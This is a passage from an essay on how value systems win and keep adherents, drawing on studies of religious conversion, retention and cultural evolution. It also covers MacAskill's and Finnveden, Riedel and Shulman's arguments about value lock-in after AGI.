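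Mormon missionaries' success in recruiting people to the same faith varied widely with how they met them. Stark and William Bainbridge published data in 1980 on all missionaries in Washington State for 1976–77, which Everton (2013) summarises in *Why Do Some Churches (and Synagogues, Temples, Mosques) Grow?* When missionaries knocked on strangers' doors, 0.1% of contacts led to recruitment. The rate was 7% when a Mormon had suggested the person but the missionaries didn't say who, and 8% when they did. It was close to 50% when the meeting took place in the home of a Mormon friend or relative.

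That last figure is the closest to the threshold in any of these studies, but the people in those living rooms were a select group. The Church's official magazine advised members to befriend outsiders first and bring up religion only later. If a Mormon befriends twenty people, two agree to meet the missionaries, and one joins, then 50% of those who met the missionaries joined, but only 5% of those befriended did. The study counts people when they joined, so the share who adopted Mormonism permanently would be lower if any later left.

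The gap between 0.1% and 50% probably reflects both the effect of friendship and the way friends choose whom to invite. Other research suggests that friendship matters in its own right. In the 1960s Stark and John Lofland watched the Unification Church's first American mission, run by Young Oon Kim, a former professor. Her lectures and press releases won no converts. The first people to join were three young housewives who became her friends after she rented a room from one of them. Some of their husbands and the husbands' colleagues followed. Several outsiders liked the doctrines but did not join, and Iannaccone says that nearly all of them had close ties to people who disapproved. Galanter likewise found that the people who joined had weaker outside ties than those who dropped out late in the sequence, although both groups accepted the beliefs and felt close to the Church to the same degree.

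How likely Ana is to adopt Ledger therefore depends on who introduces her to it and what she would lose by joining, as well as on how good its arguments are. Her existing beliefs matter too. Stark argues that people prefer a new religion that lets them keep most of the culture they already have. A Christian who becomes a Mormon keeps the Bible and adds the Book of Mormon, but one who joins the Hare Krishnas has to replace the Bible.

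A movement's reach also depends on its members' friendships with outsiders. Everton attributes the small size of the Hare Krishnas to their demand that members cut all outside ties, which left them to recruit strangers in public places. Isolating followers may help a value system keep them, but it removes the contacts through which most movements grow.

Movements that rely on converting strangers can still grow if members try often enough. A dedicated Jehovah's Witness has about a 95% chance of converting nobody in a given year, according to a paper by Iannaccone and Stark described in *Long-shot door-to-door evangelism* (2009). If the other 5% each win one convert, every 100 Witnesses gain five a year before deaths and departures, which is faster than Stark's estimate of early Christian growth.

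### How far the known cases fall short

| What people were exposed to | Share who joined | Share still in after two years |
|---|---|---|
| A Mormon missionary at the door | 0.1% | Not counted |
| A Mormon missionary, after a referral | 7–8% | Not counted |
| A Mormon missionary, in a friend's or relative's home | Close to 50% | Not counted |
| A visit to a Unification centre | Not counted | Under 0.5% |
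| A Unification weekend workshop | About 10% | About 4% |

None of these cases meets the strict threshold of more than 50% adopting permanently. In every case except the meetings in friends' homes, the share who joined was at most a sixth of that threshold, and where anyone checked two years later, the share who remained was less than a twelfth of it. Two years is far from permanent, and later departures might lower the figures further.

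Historical growth rates provide a looser limit. Suppose a value system converted 60% of the people who considered it, and each adherent persuaded one new person a year to consider it. Allowing for the shrinking supply of outsiders, it would grow from 1,000 adherents to half of a population of 60 million in about 24 years. In Stark's account, Christianity took three centuries to grow that much. None of the movements described here spread nearly as fast as the hypothetical one, so none can have been strictly viral while its adherents had ordinary contact with outsiders. A strictly viral value system could still have escaped notice if its adherents kept to themselves.

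The people in these studies are not a representative sample of everyone who might consider a value system. Workshop guests had volunteered for a weekend with the Unification Church, and randomly chosen Londoners would probably have joined at a lower rate. The choice of movements may bias the results downward. Stark observed that nearly all case studies of new religions concern groups that failed or soon would. Sociologists can count the guests at a small movement's workshops, but nobody kept similar counts for Christianity or Islam while they were growing fastest, so the missing cases are those most likely to have had high adoption rates. The Unification Church is a partial exception. Iannaccone calls it one of the most successful new movements of its time, though its full-time American membership never exceeded a few thousand.

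As in the Ledger example, an average can hide a minority who adopt a value system very readily. Barker found that converts were disproportionately white, middle-class and idealistic, and were often looking for a religious answer to the world's problems. If all 40 of the lasting members from 1,000 workshop guests had come from a group of 60 such people, the Church would have kept two thirds of that group and been viral for a typical member of it, even though only 4% of all guests became lasting members. Neither Barker nor Galanter identified a group with a rate that high. But someone who resembles the converts should expect a higher than average risk, and the published averages don't show how much higher.

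## Checking whether adopters could later change their minds

A value system that converts most of the people who consider it is viral in Neyman's sense only if they keep it permanently. Nobody can observe this directly, so a judge has to infer it from what keeps followers in place, how many leave anyway, and what might one day stop people from leaving.

### Rules against considering anything else

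In *Balancing exploration and resistance to memetic threats after AGI*, Neyman imagines a value system that includes a rule against considering any change to one's values. Someone who fully adopted it would never consider an alternative, so they would never find a reason to abandon it.

He adds that this doesn't work today, because people obey their value systems imperfectly. They may look at other ideas even when they think they shouldn't. Suppose Ledger has a rule against considering rival ideas, and a follower who comes across one a week obeys the rule 99% of the time. The chance that she has considered no rival is 0.99⁵², or about 59%, after one year and about 7% after five. Most people who consider a rival will not adopt it, but the rule was supposed to keep them from considering it.

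The rule also depends on belief in Ledger, so a follower has less reason to obey it once she starts to doubt Ledger, which is when it is most needed. Neyman expects the danger to grow if sophisticated mind-control technology arrives, since people might then obey such a rule without lapses.

### Doctrines that absorb criticism

A doctrine may explain away the objections its followers do hear. Suppose Ledger teaches that people mock archives because they are afraid of being remembered. A follower can then take any such mockery as confirmation. The philosopher Karl Popper complained that the Marxists and psychoanalysts he had known as a young man in Vienna could find support for their theories in anything that happened.

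Probability theory shows where this reasoning fails. An observation supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. If people would mock archives just as often whether or not Ledger was right, the mockery is no evidence either way. Mockery and its absence can't both count in Ledger's favour, because a follower's present confidence in a claim H has to equal the average of what it would be after seeing an event E and after not seeing it:

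P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E).

Suppose she is 80% confident in Ledger and expects mockery nine times in ten and a friendly reception otherwise. If mockery would raise her confidence to 82%, a friendly reception should lower it to 62%. If friendly receptions also make her more confident, she has made a mistake, and no amount of experience will correct the mistake.

A true view can also come with an unflattering account of its critics. Doctors who linked smoking to lung cancer were right that tobacco companies paid for much of the doubt. But they also had evidence that anyone could check, so they didn't need to defend their view by pointing to their critics' motives. Such an account is a warning sign mainly when followers use it instead of answering the objection.

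### What leaving costs

A follower who accepts the objections may still stay if leaving would mean losing her friends, her job or her home. *Sacrifice and Stigma* (Iannaccone, 1992), the standard economic account of demanding groups, argues that even perfectly rational members can benefit from strange rules and sacrifices. *Why Churches Need Free-riders* (McBride, 2014) explains how. Much of what a church offers, such as fervour and close friendships, comes from its members, and people are tempted to enjoy it without contributing. Rules about clothing, food or drink make life outside the group harder, so people with little commitment stay away and those who join get more from one another. In American surveys from 1987 to 1989, members of strict churches gave an average of 3.4% of their income, compared with 2.2% in the less strict churches.

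This theory is mainly about who joins, so it complicates any inference from low departure rates to how hard a group is to leave. Suppose a lenient group admits 20 committed people and 80 casual ones, and all the casual ones drift away. It keeps 20% of its members. A strict group whose rules deter the casual people admits only the 20 committed ones and keeps 100%. The strict group's retention rate is five times as high, although the same 20 people would have stayed in either group.

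Strict groups can also make leaving a loss in itself. Everyday Sociology Blog's *Strict vs. Lax Churches* (2008) notes that members have invested a lot in their church and lose that investment if they leave. Part of it is what economists call religious capital, the knowledge, skills and familiarity that are useful only within a particular group. McBride argues that this capital grows with exposure and makes taking part more rewarding, so a member of twenty years gives up more than a newcomer.

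Suppose Ana values her life among Ledger's followers at 40 units and a life elsewhere at 60, but would lose 30 units by leaving. She would stay even if she no longer believed in Ledger, because 60 − 30 is less than 40. People who stay for this reason after giving up a group's values are not permanent adopters in Neyman's sense, since they would leave if they had less to lose. But they still work for Ledger, and their children grow up in it.

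Some members of demanding groups stay because they like the group. When a 1988 survey asked Americans to grade how well their church met their spiritual needs, members of strict churches gave an average of 3.19 out of 4 and members of less strict ones 2.82. McBride calls these figures only suggestive, because people choose their churches and some denominations had very few respondents. Still, someone who stays in a demanding group isn't necessarily stuck there.

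In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) used data on 83 communes in the 19th-century United States to test a related theory, that costly rituals and taboos help a group cooperate. If so, communes that demanded more of their members should have lasted longer. The results supported parts of the theory. Religious communes were stricter than secular ones and lasted far longer, but they also differed in their beliefs, so this contrast alone cannot show that strictness kept them going.

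A commune's lifespan is also a poor measure of how long its members stay or keep their beliefs. A commune of 100 people that loses ten and recruits ten every year can last a century, even though the average member stays for ten years. Another may go bankrupt after five years while all its members still hold their beliefs.

### Control of information

Followers may never hear objections if someone controls what they read and whom they meet. The Unification Church isolated its workshop guests almost completely, and about 90% still didn't join, so a weekend of isolation was not enough to recruit most people. Governments can isolate people for decades and remove those who hold other views.

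MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) gives examples of religious suppression. Between 1209 and 1229, a crusade launched by Pope Innocent III killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. In 16th-century England, Mary I burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later, Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed scores of Catholics.

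MacAskill uses these cases to show how often people in power try to entrench their values. The cases also show how such attempts fail. Mary's policy ended when she died because her successor wanted a different one. Killing the Cathars removed a rival to Catholicism, but it did not stop later Europeans from inventing new ones.

### How many people leave

People do leave the value systems they grew up in, often in large numbers. *Around the World, Many People Are Leaving Their Childhood Religions* (Lesage, Starr and Miner, 2025) draws on Pew Research Center surveys that asked nearly 80,000 adults in 36 countries about their current and childhood religions. Half of South Korean adults had changed religion, along with 36% in the Netherlands, 28% in the United States and 21% in Brazil. In India, Israel, Nigeria and Thailand, at least 95% had not.

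The share of people who stay in the same religion varies widely by country. Among people who grew up Christian, 99% are still Christian in the Philippines, but only 57% in Sweden and 51% in South Korea. Most of those who left now have no religion. Among people raised without a religion, 92% still have none in Japan, but only 63% in Argentina. A judge therefore can't treat permanence as a fixed property of a value system, because it depends partly on the country.

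Pew Research Center's *Globally, 1 in 10 adults under 55 have left their childhood religion* (2025) covers adults aged 18 to 54 in 117 countries and territories. The table uses its worldwide figures and adds two countries from Lesage and colleagues. If converts stayed at the same rate, the last column shows what share of the people who consider a value system would have to adopt it for more than half of those people to adopt it permanently.

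| People who grew up | Share who still identify that way | Adoption rate needed for more than 50% to adopt permanently |
|---|---|---|
| Hindu or Muslim, worldwide | 99% | 51% |
| With no religion, worldwide | 93% | 54% |
| Christian, worldwide | 83% | 60% |
| Buddhist, worldwide | 78% | 64% |
| Christian, United States | 73% | 68% |
| Christian, South Korea | 51% | 98% |

The assumption about converts is doubtful. People who grew up in a religion have family ties and habits that converts lack, and most of the converts Barker followed in the Unification Church left within two years. But converts have chosen the religion, while someone who grew up in it may never have cared about it.

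High retention also has several possible causes. Pew Research Center notes that Algeria, Brunei, Egypt and Malaysia penalise citizens who leave Islam for another religion, and that many Indian states have laws against conversion. Some people who have stopped believing may not tell an interviewer, especially where admitting it is risky. Retention also tends to be lower in richer, better-educated countries. A median of 18% of adults under 55 have switched in countries that score high on the United Nations' index of human development, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy, compared with 3% in countries with low scores. Thailand and many Muslim-majority countries have less switching than their level of development would suggest.

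These surveys measure what people call themselves, which is only a rough guide to their values. A Swede who stops calling herself Christian may keep most of the moral views she learned in church. A Catholic who becomes a Protestant does not count as having switched, even if the change transformed her life. The surveys also don't show when people left, and they count anyone who left and came back as having stayed. They do show that even old religions that have long taught children and discouraged doubt lose a large share of their members in some countries.

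### What technology could change

All these figures describe people who live for about eighty years, can't edit their own minds and can't decide what their children will believe. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that AI could remove these limits within years or decades of AGI's arrival.

The most direct way for individuals to make their values permanent is to modify themselves deliberately. At present people can change their preferences only clumsily, for instance by finding new friends or taking up meditation. A digital person's beliefs and preferences would exist as code or as the numerical weights of a neural network, so someone who understood these well enough could edit them precisely. Biological people might eventually do the same by changing their brains. MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who chooses unshakeable certainty that his religion is true, so that no later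 evidence could rationally change his mind. Others might modify themselves to prove their loyalty, or because their community expects it. Someone who chooses to want to obey a teacher could also choose to want to keep that preference, which would protect it from later change.

This would remove the imperfect obedience that defeats Neyman's self-protecting value system today. But it requires that people can lock one belief in place without damaging the rest of their thinking, and nobody knows whether human minds work that way. It also requires that nobody reverses the edit. A technician who can make Ana certain of Ledger can presumably also restore her doubts. Ana would refuse, so her friends would have to decide whether to override the wishes of the person she has become. That decision would probably be easier if she had agreed to a reversal in advance.

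Death has always limited how long any one person can impose their values, and very long lives would weaken that limit. MacAskill asks readers to imagine that Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s and fill the government, police and army with copies of himself. Even mortal people could pass on their values exactly if they could design their successors' preferences. MacAskill cites the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances as older scientists die and a new generation replaces them, and suggests that moral progress may work the same way. If so, moral progress would end if one generation designed the preferences of the next.

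For an individual follower, though, a long life brings more chances to leave. If 0.5% of Ledger's followers left each year, 78% would remain after fifty years but only 0.7% after a thousand. To keep more than half of them for a thousand years, Ledger would have to lose less than 0.07% a year. These figures assume a constant rate, and the followers most likely to leave would probably go first, so the real decline would be slower. Even so, long life makes values permanent only if something else has already reduced the chance of a change of mind almost to zero.

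In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman point out that digital error correction could preserve a statement of values, or a whole mind that interprets it, for millions or even billions of years with almost no risk of an error. Keeping copies in many places would protect the information from local disasters.

But a civilisation could preserve the wording of its values perfectly and still misapply them. Wei Dai, replying to *AGI and Lock-in*, imagined a civilisation that has locked in the goal of producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems finds a seemingly convincing argument that a new way of arranging matter would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but all the civilisation's AI systems share a flaw in reasoning that leads them to accept it, and the new arrangement produces something other than pleasure.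 The civilisation would then have abandoned its goal in practice while still officially holding it. Finnveden broadly agreed. He answered that a civilisation could make its thinking more reliable by repeating it under many conditions and having many people and AI systems review each argument, but he left open how correct the result would be.

Institutions run by AI could guard against some drift of this kind. *AGI and Lock-in* describes how people might set one up, starting by aligning an AI system with the chosen values. For a difficult decision, the institution could restart a copy of the original system, which has had no time to change, and tell it only what it needs to know. It could also ask several copies with slightly different experience and follow the majority. If each copy had an independent 10% chance of error, a majority of three would be wrong 2.8% of the time and a majority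 of five 0.9%. Voting would not help in Wei Dai's case, where every copy has the same flaw.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that such an institution could prevent practically any internal drift it wanted to. Their argument assumes that people learn how to align advanced AI with a chosen goal, which they concede nobody yet knows how to do. They argue that the institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers backed it, though they think it plausible that less support would be enough. If careful moral reflection tends to lead everyone to similar conclusions, only institutions that refused some kinds of philosophical inquiry could keep an arbitrary set of values. Such an institution would follow the rule against considering other values far more reliably than people do. Ana could still change her mind about Ledger, but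 that wouldn't enable her to change the institution.

Permanence can come in stages. Forethought's essay describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who are secure for ten years use that time to become secure for another twenty, then another forty, and so on. The argument depends on each step being safer than the one before. If every step had a 10% chance of failure, the leaders would have a 35% chance of getting through ten steps, which would take about 10,000 years. If the chance of failure started at 10% and halved each time, they would have about an 81% chance of never failing.

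Something similar could happen to a follower. If Ledger can hold Ana for fifteen years by ordinary means, and technology for making values permanent arrives after ten years, she may use it while she still believes. Past departure rates would then be a poor guide to whether she will leave, because the people who left in earlier generations had decades to do so.

### Irreversibility as the mark of a trap

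One of Neyman's readers suggested looking for values that are irreversible instead of values that are bad. A judge then wouldn't have to work out where perfect reflection leads. Irreversibility is also much of what makes traps frightening, since someone who adopts bad values for a year can recover from them.

One problem with this proposal is that it would also count commitments that seem good as traps if people hold them firmly. Most people today, for example, would refuse to reconsider whether slavery is acceptable, and few of them think they should be more open-minded about it.

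A defender of the proposal can answer that these people hold their view firmly but could still change it. They can read an old defence of slavery, follow its reasoning and reply to it. Their view rests on reasons, such as the suffering of enslaved people and their wish to be free, and it would presumably change if those reasons turned out to be false. MacAskill's zealot, once he has edited his mind, would keep his belief even if the reasons for it turned out to be false. So it matters whether a person *could* change their mind if their reasons proved false, as well as whether they are likely to. MacAskill's definition of lock-in doesn't make this distinction, because it includes people who could change but won't.

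This answer deals with ordinary conviction, but not with someone who deliberately fixes a good view in place. Suppose Ana can make one of her moral views permanent. If the view is right, this protects her from losing it later, and if it is wrong, it prevents her from correcting it. Suppose a right view has a 5% chance of later corruption and a wrong one a 50% chance of later correction, and that ending up wrong is equally bad in both cases. Fixing the view is then worthwhile if

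0.05 × P(right) > 0.5 × P(wrong),

which means that she must be more than about 91% sure of it. Most people are much surer than that about slavery. By this reasoning a permanent commitment against slavery looks like a sensible precaution, and MacAskill notes that *not* locking in one's values can seem reckless if it might let a fascist regime take over later.

He also notes that a fascist could say the same about liberal democracy. Aristotle may well have been more than 91% sure that slavery was justified, and Ledger's followers are sure of Ledger. The calculation is a good guide only for people whose confidence is a reliable sign that they are right. To check this, a judge has to ask again whether the values are good, which is the question the appeal to irreversibility was meant to avoid.

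The scope of a commitment also matters. A permanent refusal to keep slaves rules out one practice and leaves people free to change their minds about nearly everything else, while Ledger dictates what to do with every available resource. If both turned out to be mistaken, people would probably lose far more by being stuck with Ledger.

Irreversibility is therefore necessary for a trap but not sufficient. Checking for it is most useful when a judge can't tell whether a value system is good, because irreversibility makes a mistake more serious and is a reason to wait.

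### Questions for a judge

A judge can begin with the adopters themselves and then look at what surrounds them.

- How many people have left after ten or twenty years, and how many had a real chance to? Former followers are better witnesses than current ones, though those who speak publicly may be unusually bitter.
- What would a follower lose by leaving tomorrow? If the answer includes her family or her livelihood, some of the people who stay have probably stopped believing.
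- Do departures rise when the cost falls, for instance when followers move abroad or a law changes? If they do, the penalties were holding people more than the values were.
- Can a follower name something that would change her mind? She should answer before the event, since afterwards she can reinterpret it.
- Can she describe the best objection in terms its supporters would accept, and does she know anyone who left because of it?
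- Does the value system encourage followers to fix their beliefs by technical means, or to design children or AI systems that will share them? If so, past departures say little about the future.
- If someone has already fixed their values, who is able to undo it, and did they consent to that beforehand? A stored copy of their earlier mind would help only if somebody else controlled it and was willing to use it.

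## Tracing how harmful value systems spread without a designer

A value system can become good at winning and keeping followers without anyone designing it to. This happens through selection on transmission, which resembles natural selection. People hold slightly different versions of a value system, and the people they influence tend to end up with a similar version. The versions that followers pass on more often become more common.

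Suppose Ledger's founder dies without saying whether followers should recruit. Half think they should tell strangers about the archives, and half think they should keep the matter private. In each generation, talkative followers leave an average of 1.5 successors each and quiet ones leave one, and successors adopt the version of whoever taught them. After ten generations, talkative followers outnumber quiet ones by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, though nobody decided that Ledger should become a recruiting movement. The result would be the same if the talkative version made its followers miserable, as long as they kept recruiting at that rate.

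Other differences can then build up in the same way. If some talkative followers also teach that doubt is shameful, and fewer of their converts leave, that version will spread too. After enough rounds, Ledger may look as though somebody designed it to capture people.

In *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness*, the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the environmental scientist Peter Richerson describe something similar among American churches. Ambitious preachers start many small sects, mostly based on familiar themes, and only a tiny fraction grow beyond their first recruits. Even Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, borrowed most of his ideas from frontier Protestantism, Freemasonry and local treasure-hunting lore. Hiring college-educated clergy failed because they were too often dull preachers with complicated doubts about traditional doctrine. Churches that attracted more people did better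 than those with thoughtful ministers, regardless of which had the better theology.

### How conversion can make up for harm

In the growth formula given earlier, births and conversions both add followers, so a value system can grow despite doing badly on one if it does well enough on the other. Suppose a value system cuts its followers' births by 20%, so that a thousand followers who would otherwise have raised 1,000 children in it raise 800. If those 800 convert another 240 people, 30% of their own number, the next generation has 1,040 followers, a growth factor of 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04. Without conversion, the value system would shrink by a fifth each generation, leaving about 107 followers after ten.

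The larger the cut in births, the more converts the value system needs to hold steady.

| Cut in births | Converts needed per 100 children raised in the value system |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11 |
| 20% | 25 |
| 50% | 100 |
| 80% | 400 |

A value system that forbids its followers to have children has to replace them all with converts. The Shakers, a celibate American sect, did not recruit enough people.

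Conversion gets harder as outsiders become scarce, but the value system can still take over. Suppose the 30% rate falls in proportion to outsiders' share of the population, and that outsiders would exactly replace themselves if none of them converted. The number of followers then peaks when they make up a sixth of the population, since the conversion rate has by then fallen to 25%. But the number of outsiders is falling faster, so followers' share keeps rising. Eventually nearly everyone is a follower, and the population shrinks by about 20% a generation. With these numbers, followers would take more than a hundred generations to go from 1% of the population to half, but a value system with a higher conversion rate could get there much sooner.

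### Why people copy things that harm them

Harmful value systems can spread because people can't reliably reject what is bad for them. Boyd and Richerson's theory of cultural evolution (*Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, 1985) explains why. People learn most of what they know from others, and they use shortcuts to decide what to copy. Boyd and Richerson call this process biased transmission because the shortcuts bias which ideas spread.

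Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, distinguishes three kinds of bias in how people adopt ideas. Content bias means choosing an idea for its apparent merits. Context bias means copying people because of who they are, for instance because they are successful or because others look up to them (prestige bias). Frequency-dependent bias means choosing an idea based on how many people hold it. For example, if 60% of a village holds a belief, a newcomer with a conformist bias has a more than 60% chance of adopting it.

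Prestige bias can lead people badly astray. *Hail Richerson & Boyd*, a blog post by the economist Robin Hanson, quotes an account of an experiment on opinions about student activism. Some participants first heard the view of an expert on activism, some heard that of an expert on the Ming dynasty, and some heard no one's. People tended to agree with whichever expert they had heard, and the Ming expert was just as persuasive as the activism expert.

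Boyd and Richerson argue that evolution could not have stopped people from copying mistakes without also removing the benefits of learning from others. Their main example is the kayak, which Arctic hunters improved over many generations and no one could have designed alone. A young Aleut can try one or two changes to his father's design, but he can't test every choice of frame, skin and joint. He does best to copy most of it on trust, even though he will sometimes copy mistakes. Boyd and Richerson compare this to our sense of taste. Bitterness is a useful warning of poison, but some poisons aren't bitter, and some bitter plants are good food once cooked. To avoid both kinds of error, the tongue would have to analyze chemicals as thoroughly as a laboratory does.

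Research on how innovations spread suggests that people adopt an idea more readily if they can try it out and see the results. A hunter soon learns whether his kayak leaks, but people have a much harder time finding out whom to marry or how to divide their lives between work and family. On such questions they mostly follow custom. Value systems are even harder to test, because adopting one also changes the standard a follower uses to judge the results.

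The LessWrong post *Value Claims (In Particular) Are Usually Bullshit* (johnswentworth, 2024) argues that parasitic memes, whose main function is to get themselves copied, tend to be claims about value. A false factual claim usually conflicts with other things people know, but hardly any fact could refute the post's example, that it is especially virtuous to eat yellow cherries from Switzerland. People who believe such a claim also have a reason to repeat it, since they will think it kind to tell others about something highly virtuous. The argument is plausible, but the post offers it as a rule of thumb, not as the result of a study. It also applies to true claims about value, which are just as hard to check and which people have just as much reason to share.

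### Low fertility

Boyd and Richerson's best-known example of harmful culture is the fall in birth rates. Over the past 200 years, people in very different societies have increasingly limited their families to around two children or fewer, even as they became rich enough to raise more. In their theory, a behaviour is "maladaptive" if it reduces the number of descendants people leave. Such a behaviour need not be "bad" in Neyman's sense, since a couple who would rather have one child and two careers may be right about what is good for them.

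Richerson and Boyd (2005), in *Not By Genes Alone*, explain the fall in family size mainly by prestige. Modern economies need managers, teachers and other professionals, and people who put off having children to study and work have an advantage in the fierce competition for these jobs. They are therefore more likely to end up in positions where others notice and imitate them. A teacher with no children can influence hundreds of other people's children. The ambitions that lead to such careers spread, and family size falls as a side effect. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* describes this imitation as a rule of thumb that helps people on average but in this case leaves them with fewer descendants.

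Several mathematical models that Colleran reviews show when this could happen. In one by Ihara and Feldman, parents are slightly inclined to pass on a taste for education. Children with more schooling learn more from teachers and less from their parents, and a preference for small families spreads along with the schooling. Kendal and colleagues found that such a preference can take over even when natural selection strongly favours large families, if people learn a lot from their peers and don't conform too strongly to the existing norm. Borenstein and colleagues found that a less educated group in contact with other groups can adopt the preference earlier than it would alone. In Fogarty and colleagues' model, new norms don't bring fertility down where peers have little chance to influence one another.

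A harmful value spreads most easily where people learn a lot from outside the family, can't easily test what they learn, and are more likely to imitate those who hold it. The Amish and the Hutterites, Protestant groups that keep apart from surrounding society, seem to fit this account. Their fertility has not followed the general decline despite their considerable wealth, and Richerson and Boyd think this is because their customs block outside influence.

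Many economists explain the same facts without any harmful culture. In a modern economy, schooling raises earnings but takes years, so parents do better to have fewer children and invest more in each. This explanation also predicts that the Amish have large families, because Amish children leave school early. Colleran notes that the cultural and economic accounts often make the same predictions about individuals, which makes it hard to tell which is right. Studies of social networks give mixed evidence on how much people learn about contraception from each other. Most cultural models also assume that high-status people have fewer children, which is part of what they need to explain.

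The economic account also has a problem if it treats small families as a good strategy for leaving descendants. The children of small families would eventually have to leave more descendants than the children of large ones, and Colleran reports that nobody has found evidence of this. People may want other things more than descendants. So low fertility is fairly good evidence that values can spread against people's genetic interests, but poor evidence that values spread when they are bad for the people who hold them.

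It is also unclear whether a value that reduces births can last. A model by Kolk and colleagues predicts that if children reliably inherit their parents' preferences, people who want large families eventually dominate. In the model, low fertility persists only if people keep inventing new ways of life that attract the children of large families. In the same way, a value system that leads its followers to have fewer children must keep converting other people's children.

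### Learning from parents and learning from strangers

A parasite that can reach new hosts only through its host's offspring has to keep the host healthy enough to reproduce, while one that jumps between unrelated hosts can do more damage because it needs each host only until it reaches the next. *Social Capital Paradoxes*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, applies this to culture and credits most of the idea to a reader called Jennifer RM. A religion that parents pass to their children (vertical transmission) does better if it encourages large families and healthy, prosperous lives. If a religion spreads mainly between unrelated people (horizontal transmission), it does better by getting as much recruiting as possible out of each convert, even if this ruins them.

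The growth arithmetic supports the first half of this argument. If a value system spreads only from parents to children, every cut in its followers' births slows its growth by the same proportion, and nothing can make up for it. The arithmetic only partly supports the second half. Horizontal transmission lets harmful value systems spread, but that doesn't mean most value systems that spread this way are harmful.

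The post itself raises the obvious objection that science, education and trade depend on people learning from strangers and dealing with them, while many traditions it treats as more suspect pass from parents to children. One reader replied that people can choose whom to copy. If they can identify the best thinkers of the last generation and copy their ideas, those ideas will have passed a test other than being easy to spread. Richerson and Boyd also stress that people choose which parts of their culture to adopt and which to neglect, though this doesn't settle whether such choices tend to favour good values.

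This kind of filter fails if people can fake the signs that others look for. The reader who proposed it pointed out that someone who can no longer tell good thinkers from impostors will copy whatever makes an impostor convincing. The post gives the example of online "lifehack" videos, which attract viewers with useless tricks that look clever. Reputation and enforcement can help, as when buyers rate sellers or courts uphold contracts. Science also has an advantage because checking other people's ideas is a large part of the work.

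Jennifer RM is less optimistic about filters. She suggests that small children between 1800 and 1950 would have found smoking disgusting, but came to find it attractive once their peers smoked. Establishing the harm took careful data collection and analysis. She thinks reasoning of this quality is rare, and that a small number of people produce most of it. If she is right, horizontal transmission is fairly safe for claims that researchers have the means and motive to check, and much less safe for values.

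Vertical transmission is also a limited sign of quality. As the reader who defended filters noted, it favours reproduction, which is only part of what people care about. A value system that kept girls out of school and told every couple to have ten children could pass down a family line for centuries while making many of its followers unhappy. It could also tell them to take their neighbours' land, which might benefit their own families.

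### Old religions as tamed parasites

Jennifer RM thinks Dawkins was "just wrong" about traditional religion when he compared religious faith to a virus, because most religious people learned their faith from their parents. In her view, a religion that families have handed down for many generations is more like a tamed parasite. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy, are a similar case. They descend from bacteria that once lived independently, but they now reproduce with their host cell, and neither can survive without the other. Young cults are small and change quickly, and she thinks older civilisations must tame them or succumb to them.

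This is a reasonable correction to the idea that all religions are viruses. Versions of a religion that ruined the families who held them would tend to disappear along with those families. But the argument rests on an analogy, and she gives no data on whether old religions are better for their followers than new ones. Christianity and Islam have also sought converts throughout their history, so neither has depended on families alone to spread.

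A parasite that has become harmless can become dangerous again. Jennifer RM mentions viruses that insert themselves into a bacterium's genes and may help it for many generations, but often kill its descendants in the end. An old religion might likewise become harmful if a new technology made it much easier to recruit strangers than to raise children in the faith. Someone judging a thousand-year-old value system should therefore consider how it gains followers now, as well as its age.

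Another commenter turned the comparison against Dawkins, suggesting that atheism was the real virus because atheists have fewer children. This is a fair reply on a purely biological measure, but it also shows that such a measure is of little use in judging which view is true or worth living by.

### Cultural drift

Values can also become harmful without spreading easily, if nothing removes the harmful ones. Hanson argues in *Our Big Oops* that this is now happening across the world. He compares culture to a car that stays on the road only if the driver steers quickly enough for the speed and the bends. Culture is corrected when there are many different cultures and those that go wrong fail.

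Three hundred years ago, he says, the world had hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures. Their environment changed slowly, and war, famine and disease often destroyed cultures that had adopted harmful habits, so neighbours replaced them. Since then these cultures have merged, first into a few hundred national ones and then into a single culture shared by the world's elites. Because of peace and wealth, cultures now hardly ever die, while activists keep changing them for reasons unrelated to survival. Suppose each culture has a 1% chance per century of adopting a ruinous norm. Among 100,000 separate cultures, about 1,000 adopt one each century, and the rest can replace them. With only one culture, a ruinous norm may be less likely in any given century, but no neighbours remain to replace that culture when it adopts one.

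Hanson thinks technology and business methods still improve quickly, because one person or firm can try something new without waiting for everyone else. He worries about norms that people can't easily change alone, such as how much status a society gives to parents. Low fertility is his main example, and he thinks rising mental illness and excessive regulation may be others. Some of the change may be random, and some may be a return to tendencies, such as laziness, that earlier cultures held in check.

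He expects the correction to come from small religious groups with high birth rates, such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews), whose numbers have been doubling about every twenty years. At that rate, a group of one million would pass eight billion after 13 doublings, or 260 years. Stark's early Christians grew almost as fast, though largely by conversion. The projection assumes that these groups will keep nearly all their children as members and find enough land and work for them. Both may be much easier for small groups than for large ones.

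Hanson's argument depends on judging cultures by whether they survive and grow. MacAskill rejects this standard. In a passage Hanson quotes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill says that higher fertility or faster economic growth doesn't make a society morally superior. He expects moral views to improve mainly through reason, reflection and empathy. Hanson doubts that deliberation has changed values much so far. In *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* he concedes that fast cultural change might be fine if reason were driving it, but he sees the long fall in fertility as a sign that it isn't. He also points out that people who hope to achieve something through their descendants need to have descendants.

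This last point is a good reason to care about survival, but not to treat it as the measure of good values. Slavery lasted for thousands of years in a world with all the variety and harsh competition that Hanson thinks we have lost, and was abolished as both were declining. Fertility fell in the same period. Weaker selection lets values change in more directions, some of which may be better.

### Do people copy ideas at all?

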